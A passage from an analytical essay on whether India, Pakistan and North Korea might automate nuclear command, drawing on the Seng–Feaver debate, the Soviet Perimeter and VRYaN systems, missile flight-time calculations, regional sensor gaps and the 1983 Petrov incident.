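If these states rely on people, it matters whether a small nuclear force can be safe without elaborate technology. Jordan Seng and Peter Feaver debated this in *Security Studies* in 1997, a year before India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. In *Less is More*, Seng claimed that small nuclear states had advantages in command and control. He argued that a few weapons need only a few custodians, whom leaders can choose carefully and watch closely, and that simple procedures leave less to go wrong.

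Feaver replied in *Neooptimists and the Enduring Problem of Nuclear Proliferation* that small forces still face the always/never problem. An enemy can more easily destroy a small force, so its owners have reason to keep it ready for use, which weakens the safeguards. He also thought that optimists underestimated the risk of preventive attack. Israel had struck nuclear or weapons programmes in Egypt and Iraq, and the United States had attacked Iraq's, so a new nuclear state could not assume it would be safe from attack while it learned to manage its weapons.

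The record so far supports Seng, since none of the three states is known to have had an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. Arceneaux (2019) recalls in *Beyond the Rubicon* that larger and richer forces have had embarrassing failures. In 2007 the US Air Force loaded six nuclear weapons onto a bomber by mistake, flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana and left them unprotected for about ten hours before anyone noticed.

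But a clean record over a few decades is weak evidence about a rare event, and governments can hide near misses. India and Pakistan have also kept their weapons unassembled for most of that time. Their record is therefore better evidence about storing a small arsenal than about running one that is assembled and dispersed.

The arsenals are also now too large for Seng's argument. By SIPRI's estimates, the three states together have around 420 warheads. Pakistan has added battlefield missiles that would need many crews near the front, and North Korea seems to be doing the same. A small programme did not guarantee trustworthy insiders either. A. Q. Khan, Pakistan's most prominent nuclear scientist, illicitly passed nuclear technology to Iran and others. Pakistan then began to screen everyone in its nuclear programme every two years, checking their finances, associates and mental health. It still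 relied on people, but it needed a bureaucracy to screen them.

India's strikes in May 2025 support Feaver's point about attacks on small forces, though India was fighting a conventional conflict and not trying to disarm Pakistan. Arceneaux finds that most nuclear states try to prevent accidents and unauthorised use, as the optimists expected, but that a severe conventional threat leads states to put readiness ahead of safety, as the pessimists feared. He also criticises both camps for choosing examples that suit them, with optimists citing the absence of nuclear war and pessimists citing near misses. So far, Seng's confidence seems reasonable for peacetime storage, but Feaver's warning is about crises, when Pakistan and probably North Korea would abandon the arrangements that have kept their weapons safe.

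### Would a ruler accept a machine?

Some expect people to stay in charge because rulers want to keep the decision for themselves. Pakistan's leaders have fought over control of the bomb. After starting the weapons programme in 1972, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto put a close friend in charge of the atomic energy commission. The army took over the programme when it deposed him in 1977. His daughter Benazir had to promise not to change nuclear policy before she could become prime minister in 1988. In 2007, General Pervez Musharraf issued an ordinance that protected the army's position.

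Autocrats should be even more reluctant to give up control, because the weapons help keep them in power. Arceneaux makes this point about rival politicians and officers, and applying it to machines is an inference, though a reasonable one. If a ruler's missiles would launch under a fixed condition, he can't bargain over that condition in a crisis or change his mind once a sensor has reported that it is met. Kim might also dislike a system that made him less necessary.

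Predelegation also gives the decision away, which weakens this argument. A ruler who tells a brigadier to use his judgement if communications fail has accepted that someone else may start a nuclear war. In one respect he has given up more control than he would to a machine, because the machine would follow the rule he set and the brigadier might not. The ruler can limit predelegation to a crisis, but he could also leave a machine switched off until then.

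So a wish for personal control can't explain why a ruler would choose officers over software. He might prefer officers because they can notice when a broken antenna is the only reason the radio is silent. Or he might prefer software because he distrusts his officers. His choice would depend on which he trusted more, and North Korea's leader has reasons to doubt both.

Of the three states, India offers the best evidence for the political argument. Its leaders have kept the decision with the prime minister or his successor and have accepted some risk that retaliation would fail. Pakistan's preparations suggest that its army would rather share the ability to fire than lose it. Narang writes that it would not be irrational for North Korea's Kim to delegate quickly or to adopt a dead hand, since both would address his fear of losing contact with his forces. Proof that Kim had given his officers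 authority to launch would therefore not rule out an automated backup.

### Promises and votes

India has publicly endorsed human control. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, addressed the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that he said the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans". Indian Defense News' *India Urges Legally Binding Nuclear Disarmament Framework At UN* (2026) paraphrases him more strongly, as saying that machines should never have ultimate authority over a launch. The statement is slight evidence against Horowitz's expectation that insecure states will be less willing to make such promises.

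Pakistan and North Korea have laws on who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but these laws do not commit either country to keeping machines out of the decision.

None of the three states supported the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which calls for people to keep control of nuclear command systems that include AI. The First Committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. India and Pakistan abstained in that second vote and North Korea voted against, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

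These votes are a poor guide to which states might automate nuclear command. RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Britain, France and the United States voted against it alongside North Korea, although all three had already promised to keep humans in charge. A government may oppose a text because it dislikes outside scrutiny of its nuclear forces or because of who proposed it. Disagreement was also normal that year. The United Nations recorded that 49 of the 63 texts the committee adopted went to a vote. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, described the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

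If the committee votes on a similar text in 2026, India could support it and bring its vote into line with Tewari's statement. That would make India's position clearer, but other states would still learn little about its equipment, because nobody outside the government can inspect the software. Tewari's quoted words also cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so India could automate warning, advice to leaders and the delivery of orders without contradicting them. Predelegation would be consistent with them too, since an officer who fires without an order is still a human making the decision.

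A public promise has some value because it gives officials who oppose a risky system something to cite and makes the system more embarrassing if others discover it. India's promise also fits its older policies. Since 1998 it has sponsored an annual UN resolution urging nuclear states to take their weapons off high alert, and it has long stored its own warheads apart from their missiles. The storage is better evidence than the public statements because it slows India's own response, which would be a serious disadvantage to accept just for show.

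## The case that scarce capacity leads to crude automation

A state that is short of engineers and sensors can still automate, but it may do so badly. Software that compares a few readings with fixed rules needs no modern chips or training data, and the Soviet Union had such a system in service in the 1980s. On this view, India, Pakistan and North Korea could all build a machine that scores the danger of an attack or passes on launch authority. But they might lack the sensors to cross-check readings, the testing to find faults, and the specialists to notice when a rule no longer fits.

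The view that scarce capacity leads to crude automation is inferred from Soviet history and from what the three states have announced. Nobody has shown that a poor nuclear state has built a dead hand. The argument also relies on the brittleness that Horowitz and colleagues attribute to automation. Drills are predictable because the people who run them also write the script. A crude system could therefore pass every drill and still fail in a nuclear war, which would be highly unpredictable.

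### Perimeter

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that anyone would survive to order retaliation. Probably no more than three of them could authorise nuclear use, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. Only the top leadership could release the codes that unlocked the strategic missiles, and if it failed to act, the Board wrote, the arsenal would "probably sit by, helpless". Three general secretaries of the Communist Party died between November 1982 and March 1985. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, seemed to question in public whether such old and ill men could decide in time, and the Board thought he might have been hinting at predelegation.

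Perimeter used automation to deal with the same problem. It was designed to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack had destroyed the Kremlin, the defence ministry and the communications between them. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a specialist in missile communications, was assigned to perfect what West Hawaii Today (2012) calls a troubled and "partially automatic" system. It went on combat duty in 1985, though *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) gives the date as 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website. The paper describes Perimeter as a duplicate of the normal command system, for use if an attack destroyed the original.

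The published accounts agree on a rough sequence, though each step rests on thin evidence:

- Officials switched the system on during a crisis. This condition matters a great deal, since a system that is usually off has few chances to make a mistake.
- Sensors on the ground looked for signs of nuclear explosions. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists seismic, light and pressure readings. General Varfolomei Korobushin, in a 1992 interview that Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine* quotes, listed light, radioactivity and pressure, and said the trigger was a combination of them.
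- The attack had cut off or killed the normal chain of command.
- Officers in a deep bunker then gained the authority to retaliate.
- On their order, command missiles would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the weapons that had survived.

The accounts disagree most about the officers. Beudot describes three on duty, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* mentions no people, only sensors that detect a devastating blow and a counterattack that follows. That passage explains Perimeter's purpose and probably leaves out steps, so it is weak evidence that no human took part. The term "partially automatic" also suggests that people kept a role. Perimeter most likely transferred launch authority to a few officers and did not launch by itself, but no official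 source has settled the question.

The Center's account of this story, the History News Network text and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* all come from one 2009 article in the magazine Wired, whose main witness was Yarynich. Korobushin is a separate witness. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, General Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that Perimeter existed and was still on duty. Ryabikhin writes that official sources have disclosed nothing about how it works, but he passes on an unconfirmed claim that artificial intelligence software is at its centre. Even if this is true, it may not mean much, because the term has long covered if-then programs of the kind that engineers wrote in the 1980s.

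Perimeter removed many people from the launch process, even with officers in the bunker. Missile crews would no longer have to receive an order, check it and turn their keys. Beudot and Ryabikhin both describe missiles launching after their crews had died. The few officers who remained would have been underground, cut off from their superiors, and would have known little about the war beyond the machine's sensor readings. Those conditions are close to the worst for automation bias.

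A system like Perimeter appeals to a state with little money because it detects nuclear explosions rather than missiles in flight, so it doesn't need the satellites and long-range radars that launch on warning requires. Its electronics are forty years old, which is good evidence that a dead hand doesn't need modern technology. But Perimeter is poor evidence that one can be cheap, because the Soviet Union also paid for the bunker, the command missiles and weapons that could obey a broadcast. It also had specialists like Yarynich to fix a troubled design. A state with fewer of them might have put the same system on duty with its faults still in it.

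The Soviet case also shows how secrecy can mislead a rival. In 1990, about five years after Perimeter went on duty, the Advisory Board wrote that it had no evidence that launch authority had passed to the General Staff or to the commanders of the nuclear forces. That may be accurate, because the Board was mainly describing 1980 to 1984, and authority that passes only after the leaders are dead is not standing delegation. But a reader of the review in Washington would have believed that killing a few leaders could prevent a Soviet nuclear launch. Analysts know far less about North Korea than the Board's staff knew about the Soviet Union.

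### VRYaN

The Soviet Union also used a computer program to estimate how likely the United States was to attack. The KGB, its main intelligence service, developed the program in the 1970s and began running it in 1979. The program's name, VRYaN, stood for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Almost everything here about the program comes from the Advisory Board, which had read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. The Board could not examine the program itself and qualified many details with "reportedly".

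VRYaN calculated national strength from a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic elements. It set the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against that figure. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
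| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the KGB and the military would say that they could not guarantee the country's security |

A partly blacked-out passage adds that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. Censors removed the words that introduce this claim, so readers cannot tell who made it or how seriously the Board took it. VRYaN advised leaders and could not launch weapons itself. The Board concluded that it was apparently not connected to any military plan, and found no evidence that the Politburo had prepared plans based on the scores.

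The Soviet Union built its computer model partly because capacity was scarce. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo in the late 1970s that Western technology and the complexity of relations with Washington had made the balance too hard to assess without one. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A single number with a supposedly scientific basis may have looked more trustworthy than analysts' arguments.

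VRYaN was a sizeable project, but its reasoning was crude. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The factors reportedly came from a study of what had been decisive in the Second World War, in which only one side used nuclear weapons, and only in the last days. KGB analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The program could measure how far behind the Soviet Union was, but its data could not test whether being behind made an attack likely.

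The score may have been roughly right about Soviet weakness. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans called for. The score became misleading when the people who read it treated a measure of Soviet vulnerability as a measure of American intentions, a mistake that better sensors or more computing power would not have fixed.

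The spying that went with VRYaN had other problems. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. He ordered a special institute to draw up requirements telling KGB stations abroad which warning signs to look for. Its staff asked for more time, but he wanted the first requirements ready by November, and some officers in the field reportedly thought the rush produced poorly conceived ones. Many senior specialists on the United States had serious reservations about Andropov's view of the threat, yet the KGB instructed its stations to discover the enemy's plans for a surprise attack, as if such plans were known to exist. Officers probably had more to gain by reporting something suspicious than by reporting nothing, though this is an inference. It is also unclear how much of their reporting went into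 the database.

Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed Moscow's stated fear of an attack as propaganda. The Board disagreed six years later, partly because of evidence from defectors, including the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky. If the estimates were right, VRYaN matters less, since leaders who didn't fear an attack would not have relied on a program that predicted one. The Board's reading fits better with the secret orders to submarines and spies, which would have done little as propaganda because nobody outside could see them.

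VRYaN would be much cheaper to build today. Any of the three states could score an enemy's behaviour with a spreadsheet, but the hard part would still be choosing the indicators and knowing what a high score meant. Pakistan, for example, could count Indian troop trains, cancelled leave and aircraft movements. If its planners had only a few past crises to learn from, the weights they gave these indicators would be guesses, even if expressed as precise numbers.

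### What the three states have announced

Pakistan has made the boldest claim about automation. On 31 May 2012 it test-fired the Ra'ad, an air-launched cruise missile, and its military announced that the test had used the National Command Authority's "fully automated" Strategic Command and Control Support System. According to the statement carried by The Express Tribune, the system gives decision makers at the National Command Centre a round-the-clock picture of the situation, supports control of all strategic forces and lets staff follow a missile's flight in real time. That September Pakistan tested its Babur cruise missile with the same system, and Dawn quoted a military spokesman describing it in nearly the same words. The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Prioritizes Short-Range, Nuclear-Capable Missiles* likewise describes a system for command and control and for monitoring flights.

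These are functions for communication and display. None of them chooses a target, declares that India has attacked or releases a weapon. A system built mainly to inform decision makers also presupposes that people will decide.

*Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, by the retired brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan (2019), gives the fullest description of Pakistan's system. He writes that the National Command Centre merges data from satellites, drones and all three armed services into a common picture for both conventional and nuclear decisions. The National Command Authority decides whether to use a weapon. The Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, then releases codes that its personnel enter into the weapons. He considers launch on warning unlikely for either Pakistan or India because neither command system can guarantee timely and accurate warning.

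Khan still expects Pakistan to rely on people if communications fail, as he did in 2003 when he wrote about self-sufficient units. Field commanders would probably follow standing procedures, which he calls partial predelegation. This is his inference, and he concedes that it is unknown how sophisticated Pakistan's system is.

Pakistan's nuclear thresholds are another reason to doubt that software makes the launch decision. Khalid Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, named four in 2002: the loss of territory, the destruction of much of the armed forces, economic strangulation and domestic instability caused from outside. He deliberately left them vague. A computer can plot how far Indian tanks have advanced, but no sensor can detect when a naval blockade has begun to strangle an economy.

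North Korea calls its system Haekbangashoe, or "nuclear trigger", but its state media has described less than that name suggests. In March 2023, officials briefed Kim Jong Un on work to put a "combined management system" for nuclear weapons "onto an IT basis", according to wording reproduced by North Korea Leadership Watch. The Jakarta Post's *North Korea's Kim orders more production of weapons-grade nuclear materials* (2023) reports the state news agency KCNA's claim that recent drills had verified the system's accuracy, reliability and security. On the first day of those drills, troops repeatedly practised the procedures for issuing and receiving a nuclear order, according to state media text at North Korea Leadership Watch. Passing orders is the third of the five tasks a machine might do in nuclear command, but people may have done much of it in the drills.

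According to Michigan Public (2024), KCNA presented a drill on 22 April 2024 as the system's first demonstration. The agency had called the system verified a year earlier, but both claims could be true if the 2023 exercise tested messages and the 2024 one added live rockets. Photographs showed at least four rockets launching while Kim watched. Troops practised moving to a nuclear counterattack after the highest alert was declared, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea says leader Kim guided simulated nuclear counterattack drill* (2024).

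Outsiders disagree about what the trigger is. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup* describes it as a system that lets Pyongyang switch rocket launchers from conventional to nuclear shells. KCNA's wording fits a wider network for managing and commanding the whole force. Neither description includes a machine that detects an attack or decides to respond. Kim was present and in control throughout the drill, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attack endangered the command system, which is the situation the 2022 nuclear law covers.

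India publishes little about its command network, so the best public source is a survey of its military AI. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026), a researcher at SIPRI, found that India's advances "are not strongly nuclear-related" but could have nuclear uses later. The connections she lists are mostly indirect:

- Manufacturers use AI in producing nuclear-capable missiles, including versions of the Agni and Prithvi.
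- The navy is including AI in the management system for its next warships, nuclear vessels among them.
- An AI accelerator from the French company Thales helps to process imagery on India's Rafale aircraft.
- India has programs for evaluating patterns of threat, and is developing uncrewed aircraft and submarines for surveillance and attack.

Using AI to build a missile doesn't automate the order to fire it. Threat evaluation is the listed use closest to nuclear command, since it could influence what leaders believe, but Saalman gives no indication that it serves the Nuclear Command Authority. In 2018, an Indian defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare among possible uses of AI but gave no details. Saalman reports that Indian task forces and envoys remain reluctant to discuss the subject.

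Pakistan and North Korea claim to have digital command systems, and India has documented AI in equipment around its nuclear forces. None of the three has announced that it has automated the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Automation by small steps

A state could move towards automated launch without any leader deciding to build a dead hand. Engineers might replace voice messages with digital ones because the old radios are slow. They then put several sensor feeds on one screen and, when officers complain of too many reports, add software that hides those it ranks as unimportant. Drills reward crews who respond quickly, so commanders shorten the time for checking. Finally, planners worried about losing contact with the capital write a rule for what happens after a long silence. Each change solves a real problem, but together they leave people with less time and information to decide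 whether to refuse a launch.

Soviet missile warning partly followed this pattern. According to Ryabikhin, the satellite system's designers planned an automatic channel and a visual one, in which an operator would judge what the satellite detected. They later eliminated the visual channel. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written and checked the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be emotional. In the system Ryabikhin describes, the threat level rises automatically. The operator reports through a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and can argue that it is a mistake.

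The designers were right that operators panic and misread screens, but their change altered what a person had to do to stop a false alarm. An operator who could previously have helped decide whether there was an attack now had to contradict a warning that had already gone out, based on evidence he had not seen himself.

In South Asia, steps toward automation may begin outside the nuclear forces. Sahar Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, writes that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems there and that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for letting machines decide on nuclear use. Both are adding AI and automation to conventional weapons, air defence and surveillance. She warns that a swarm of drones, a misread radar signal or a false one planted by an enemy could mislead commanders, who might retaliate before anyone had checked the information.

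Feroz Hassan Khan's description of Pakistan's command centre makes her warning more serious. If leaders use one merged picture for conventional and nuclear decisions, an error from an air-defence program could reach the people who control nuclear weapons even if nobody had automated nuclear command. This is an inference from two separate accounts. No public source describes which programs feed Pakistan's screen, or whether officers check their output first.

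Scarce capacity makes small steps toward automation more dangerous because somebody has to keep track of how they fit together. An officer who adds an air-defence feed needs to know that a nuclear commander will rely on it later. A large defence bureaucracy can employ engineers solely to examine the whole system after every change, though large bureaucracies also fail at this. If Pakistan or North Korea has only a few people with the necessary knowledge and clearances, they are probably too busy building the next part to examine the whole system.

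A state can also stop partway through these steps. The Advisory Board reported that during the war scare the Soviet Union installed several automated networks for sending launch orders, while a few political leaders kept the authority to give those orders. Faster messages made that central control more useful. Pakistan's generals might stop at the same point, and Kim has even more reason to, since a reliable network would let him keep the decision to himself.

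### Loose words and careful crews

This case is weakest where it relies on the word "automated", which in military usage often means little more than computerised. Russia's main nuclear command network is officially an automated system, yet according to Ryabikhin it permits nuclear use only after codes arrive from at least two of three briefcases, which belong to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. "Fully automated" in Pakistan's 2012 statement could easily mean that a digital network had replaced telephones and paper maps. The statement was also part of an announcement meant to impress India, so Pakistan had no reason to describe the system modestly.

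The same caution applies to North Korea's "trigger", because the name, like the 2022 nuclear law, can frighten enemies regardless of what the equipment does. A hidden system with more authority remains possible.

Crude automation also need not be brittle in practice. A short set of rules is easy to read, so a trained crew can learn where the rules fail and ignore them when a radar they depend on is under repair. People can make up for a bad machine, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a satellite warning to be false. The Politburo likewise saw VRYaN's score drop to within five points of its critical level and did not attack.

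Perimeter has been in service for decades, and no public account describes it launching a missile by mistake, which seems to support this more relaxed view. But if officials turn it on only in a crisis, it may have been on for very few hours. Its safety would then owe more to how rarely it was on than to the quality of its rules.

A crew is a useful safeguard only if its members can learn about the outside world without relying on the machine, have enough time to do so, and have superiors who will accept a refusal. A Pakistani command post with a working telephone line and several services to consult might meet all three conditions in the early hours of a crisis. A North Korean officer in a sealed bunker, facing a display reporting the leader's death, would probably have no second source and good reason to fear punishment for hesitating.

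## Sensors and warning time

The sensors a state needs depend on what it wants to automate. A dead hand has to detect nuclear explosions on home soil, which are hard to miss. Automated launch on warning has to detect a missile in flight, identify it and work out where it is heading, all before it lands. That is difficult for any state, and short distances make it harder for India, Pakistan and North Korea. One of them could therefore have sensors good enough for a dead hand but far from good enough for automated launch on warning.

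### Explosions and missiles

A nuclear explosion above ground produces a double flash of light, a pressure wave, a shock through the earth and a burst of radiation. The instruments that record these effects are old and cheap, and seismologists use some of them every day. Perimeter reportedly relied on a mix of such readings. Speed also matters less for a dead hand because it acts after the explosions, so a minute's delay does little harm as long as some sensors and weapons survive.

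Establishing that the leaders are dead is much harder. No instrument measures this, so a machine would have to infer it from a loss of contact, which a cut cable also causes. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that India and Pakistan keep their command centres close to their political centres and have less supporting infrastructure than larger nuclear powers. This raises concern that one failure could disable the whole system.

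Explosion sensors would suit India's strategy best. India plans to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so a confirmed explosion would come close to meeting the condition its doctrine sets, although the sensors wouldn't show which neighbour was responsible. India's 1999 draft doctrine called for detonation assessment as well as early warning.

Pakistan and North Korea also fear conventional attack. India's strikes in May 2025 were conventional, and South Korea's plans for killing the North's leaders rely on conventional missiles. If such an attack destroyed the command system, a sensor built to detect nuclear explosions would not detect it. Both states could technically build a dead hand, but it would work mainly against a nuclear attack, and a conventional attack might be what destroys their leadership.

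### Flight times

*Early Warning in South Asia*, by the physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), contains the best public calculation of missile warning in the region. It divides a flight into about a minute under power, a longer period of free flight and about a minute of re-entry. For short ranges, the free flight lasts approximately *t* = √(2*d*/*g*), where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Time grows with the square root of distance because a missile must fly faster to reach a farther target. The distance from Sargodha, a Pakistani air base, to Delhi is about 7% of a typical range for American or Soviet missiles, but the flight takes more than a quarter as long.

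| Launch point and target | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Sargodha to New Delhi | 581 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra to Lahore | 608 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra to Karachi | 1,128 km | 10 minutes |
| Sargodha to Mumbai | 1,470 km | 11 minutes |
| Near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 km | 13 minutes |

An attacker can shorten these times by firing a long-range missile on a low path, known as a depressed trajectory, at a nearby target. In a computer simulation by Mian and colleagues, a missile that could have flown 1,082 kilometres covered 611 kilometres in 312 seconds and never rose above 54 kilometres. They assumed the missile's characteristics, taking some from an earlier model of Pakistan's Ghauri, and didn't claim that India or Pakistan planned such an attack. Designers of a warning system would still have to allow for a flight of about five minutes.

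The same formula gives a rough flight time for Korea. Seoul and Pyongyang are about 200 kilometres apart, so free flight would last about 200 seconds. Powered flight and re-entry would each add about a minute, for a total of a little over five minutes. An American missile would take about 30 minutes from the United States, or perhaps 10 to 15 from a submarine. Cruise missiles and stealth aircraft are slower than ballistic missiles, but North Korea might not detect them until they struck.

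### From detection to launch

A radar cannot detect a missile at the moment of launch, because the curve of the earth hides the launch site. Mian and colleagues modelled a missile fired from Sargodha at Delhi on a depressed trajectory. They assumed that an Israeli Green Pine radar, a type India had bought by 2002, was at the Indian air base of Ambala, 437 kilometres from Sargodha. Most of the radar's specifications were secret, so they estimated them from American systems.

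They estimated that the radar could in principle detect a whole missile from the side at more than 2,000 kilometres. But it would first detect this one 87 seconds after launch, when the missile had climbed to about 30 kilometres and risen above the radar's horizon. They allowed about 20 more seconds to track its path and establish that it was heading for India. The warning would therefore come about 110 seconds after launch at best, leaving about 200 seconds before impact, or about six minutes on the ordinary eight-minute path.

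Those 200 seconds would have to cover judging the alarm, deciding whether to launch, sending the order and firing the missiles. The American procedure, which the analyst Bruce Blair reconstructed from interviews with former officers, gives the warning command about three minutes to judge whether an alarm is credible. The president and his advisers then have about ten minutes to decide. Sending the launch order takes roughly two minutes, and firing the land-based missiles takes another three. If India took as long as the Americans to judge the alarm, its prime minister would have about 20 seconds left.

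Mian and colleagues conclude that any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic". They meant this as an argument against early warning rather than for automation. In *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) urged India and Pakistan to agree not to install early warning systems. They argue that if a government intends to absorb the attack and decide later, a warning gives it no useful decision to make. If it intends to launch at once, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. They add that even firing defensive interceptors at a false target is dangerous, because the other side might mistake the interceptors for an attack.

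A few minutes of warning may be more useful than the case against launch on warning suggests. A leader could reach a shelter or tell his successor to take over, and aircraft could leave their runways. None of this requires anyone to launch a nuclear weapon. But the case against launch on warning still holds. Automation could remove the time spent on judgment and discussion, but the missiles would still need to receive the order and leave the ground within about three minutes. In peacetime, India and Pakistan mostly store their warheads apart from their launchers, so most of their missiles could not do that however fast the computer was.

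### What the three states can detect

None of the three states is known to operate an infrared satellite that can detect missile launches. India has the best radars, but all three have large gaps in coverage. The table lists the main sensors that governments and analysts have described publicly.

| | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground radar | Green Pine and related Indian radars that track missiles | Air-defence radars, some of them Chinese; no known missile-warning network | Mostly old Soviet air-defence radars; no known missile-warning network |
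| Airborne radar | A small fleet with Israeli or Indian radars, plus naval helicopters | Saab 2000 aircraft with Swedish radars | One aircraft that state media showed in March 2025; performance unknown |
| Satellites | Many for imaging | A few for imaging, with Chinese help | One reconnaissance satellite, launched in November 2023 |
| Foreign data | Shares geospatial data with the United States; no public evidence of missile warnings | India says China supplied live information in May 2025 | Closer military ties with Russia; no public evidence of missile warnings |

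India's main difficulty is having to watch several directions at once. Mian and colleagues assumed that a Green Pine radar searches a third of the horizon. A radar facing Pakistani Punjab therefore can't also cover the coast near Karachi, the Chinese border and the Indian Ocean.

The EurAsian Times has cited reports that India and Russia were likely to agree on a Voronezh radar at Chitradurga in southern India. The Voronezh is built to warn of ballistic missiles at very long range, but it wouldn't help India much against the shortest flights. Chitradurga is about 1,600 kilometres from Delhi, and at that distance the curve of the earth would hide anything lower than roughly 150 kilometres. A missile from Sargodha on the depressed trajectory would stay below the radar's view for its whole flight. The radar would be more useful against long-range missiles from China or from submarines.

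Airborne radars can detect targets farther over the horizon, and India and Pakistan both used aircraft carrying them in the fighting of May 2025, according to JED's *Airborne Insight* (2025). These radars are mainly for tracking aircraft, so Mian and colleagues left India's out of their calculations. Long-range missiles are also forcing the aircraft that carry them back from the border. Air Power Asia's *Are AEW&C Conceding Space to Satellites in View of Long-Range Missiles?* (2025) cites Russian surface-to-air missiles with a range of nearly 600 kilometres and a Chinese air-to-air missile with a claimed range of more than 400. Airborne coverage is therefore likely to shrink during a war, when a warning system would need it most.

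India's experience in May 2025 suggests that its missile defences still react late. The chief executive of Digantara, an Indian space company, said in The Week's *Seconds matter* (2026) that all the interceptions relied on radar and happened as the missiles were re-entering the atmosphere. His company is working on detection from space, so he has a commercial reason to stress this delay. He also argues that earlier detection makes restraint more likely, the opposite of what Mian and colleagues concluded. He could be right about conventional missiles, since a government that can shoot them down has less need to retaliate. For nuclear weapons, the effect of earlier detection depends on whether the government plans to launch on warning.

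Warning satellites would add little warning time in South Asia. They detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, but clouds block it, so Mian and colleagues estimate that satellites would give only 30 to 60 seconds more warning than radar. India has rockets that can carry a satellite of the right size, but the sensors are hard to build. In 1979 the Soviet Union began work on satellites like the American ones, and observers still described the programme as experimental in 2002. The main benefit for India would be a second kind of evidence of a launch, in addition to radar.

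The clearest public test of Pakistan's radars came on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military said its air force had detected the object inside India and tracked it until it fell about seven minutes later. If so, Pakistan can track a fast object near the border in peacetime. But no radar could have shown whether the missile was carrying a nuclear warhead or why India had launched it.

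Pakistan could fill some of its gaps with Chinese data. In July 2025 an Indian general, Rahul Singh, said that China had given Pakistan live information on Indian deployments during the May fighting, but Pakistan denied this. China had no infrared warning satellites in 2004, but Saalman cites reports that it is now developing them. No public evidence shows that China sends Pakistan missile warnings. Any state that relied on a foreign feed would also risk the supplier delaying it, switching it off or altering it during a crisis.

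North Korea has the weakest sensors and the strongest motive to automate. Its air-defence radars are mainly for finding aircraft, and mountains would block much of their view at low angles. Its single known reconnaissance satellite passes over a given place only briefly, so it can photograph a base but cannot watch for launches. Russia could in theory share data from its own warning radars and satellites. Without that help, North Korea might have no reliable evidence of an attack until the first missile landed.

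### Petrov and the second sensor

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported that it was false. He later said he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and didn't fully trust the new system. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

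When Petrov made his decision, real missiles would still have been below the horizon of the ground radars, so the radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack. His superiors could at least have waited for the radars, because the missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive. A missile fired from Sargodha on a low path could hit Delhi in less time than that wait would have taken. Petrov also reasoned that five missiles were too few for an American first strike on the Soviet Union. That reasoning would be less useful in South Asia or Korea, where five missiles would be a plausible opening attack on Delhi, Islamabad or Pyongyang.

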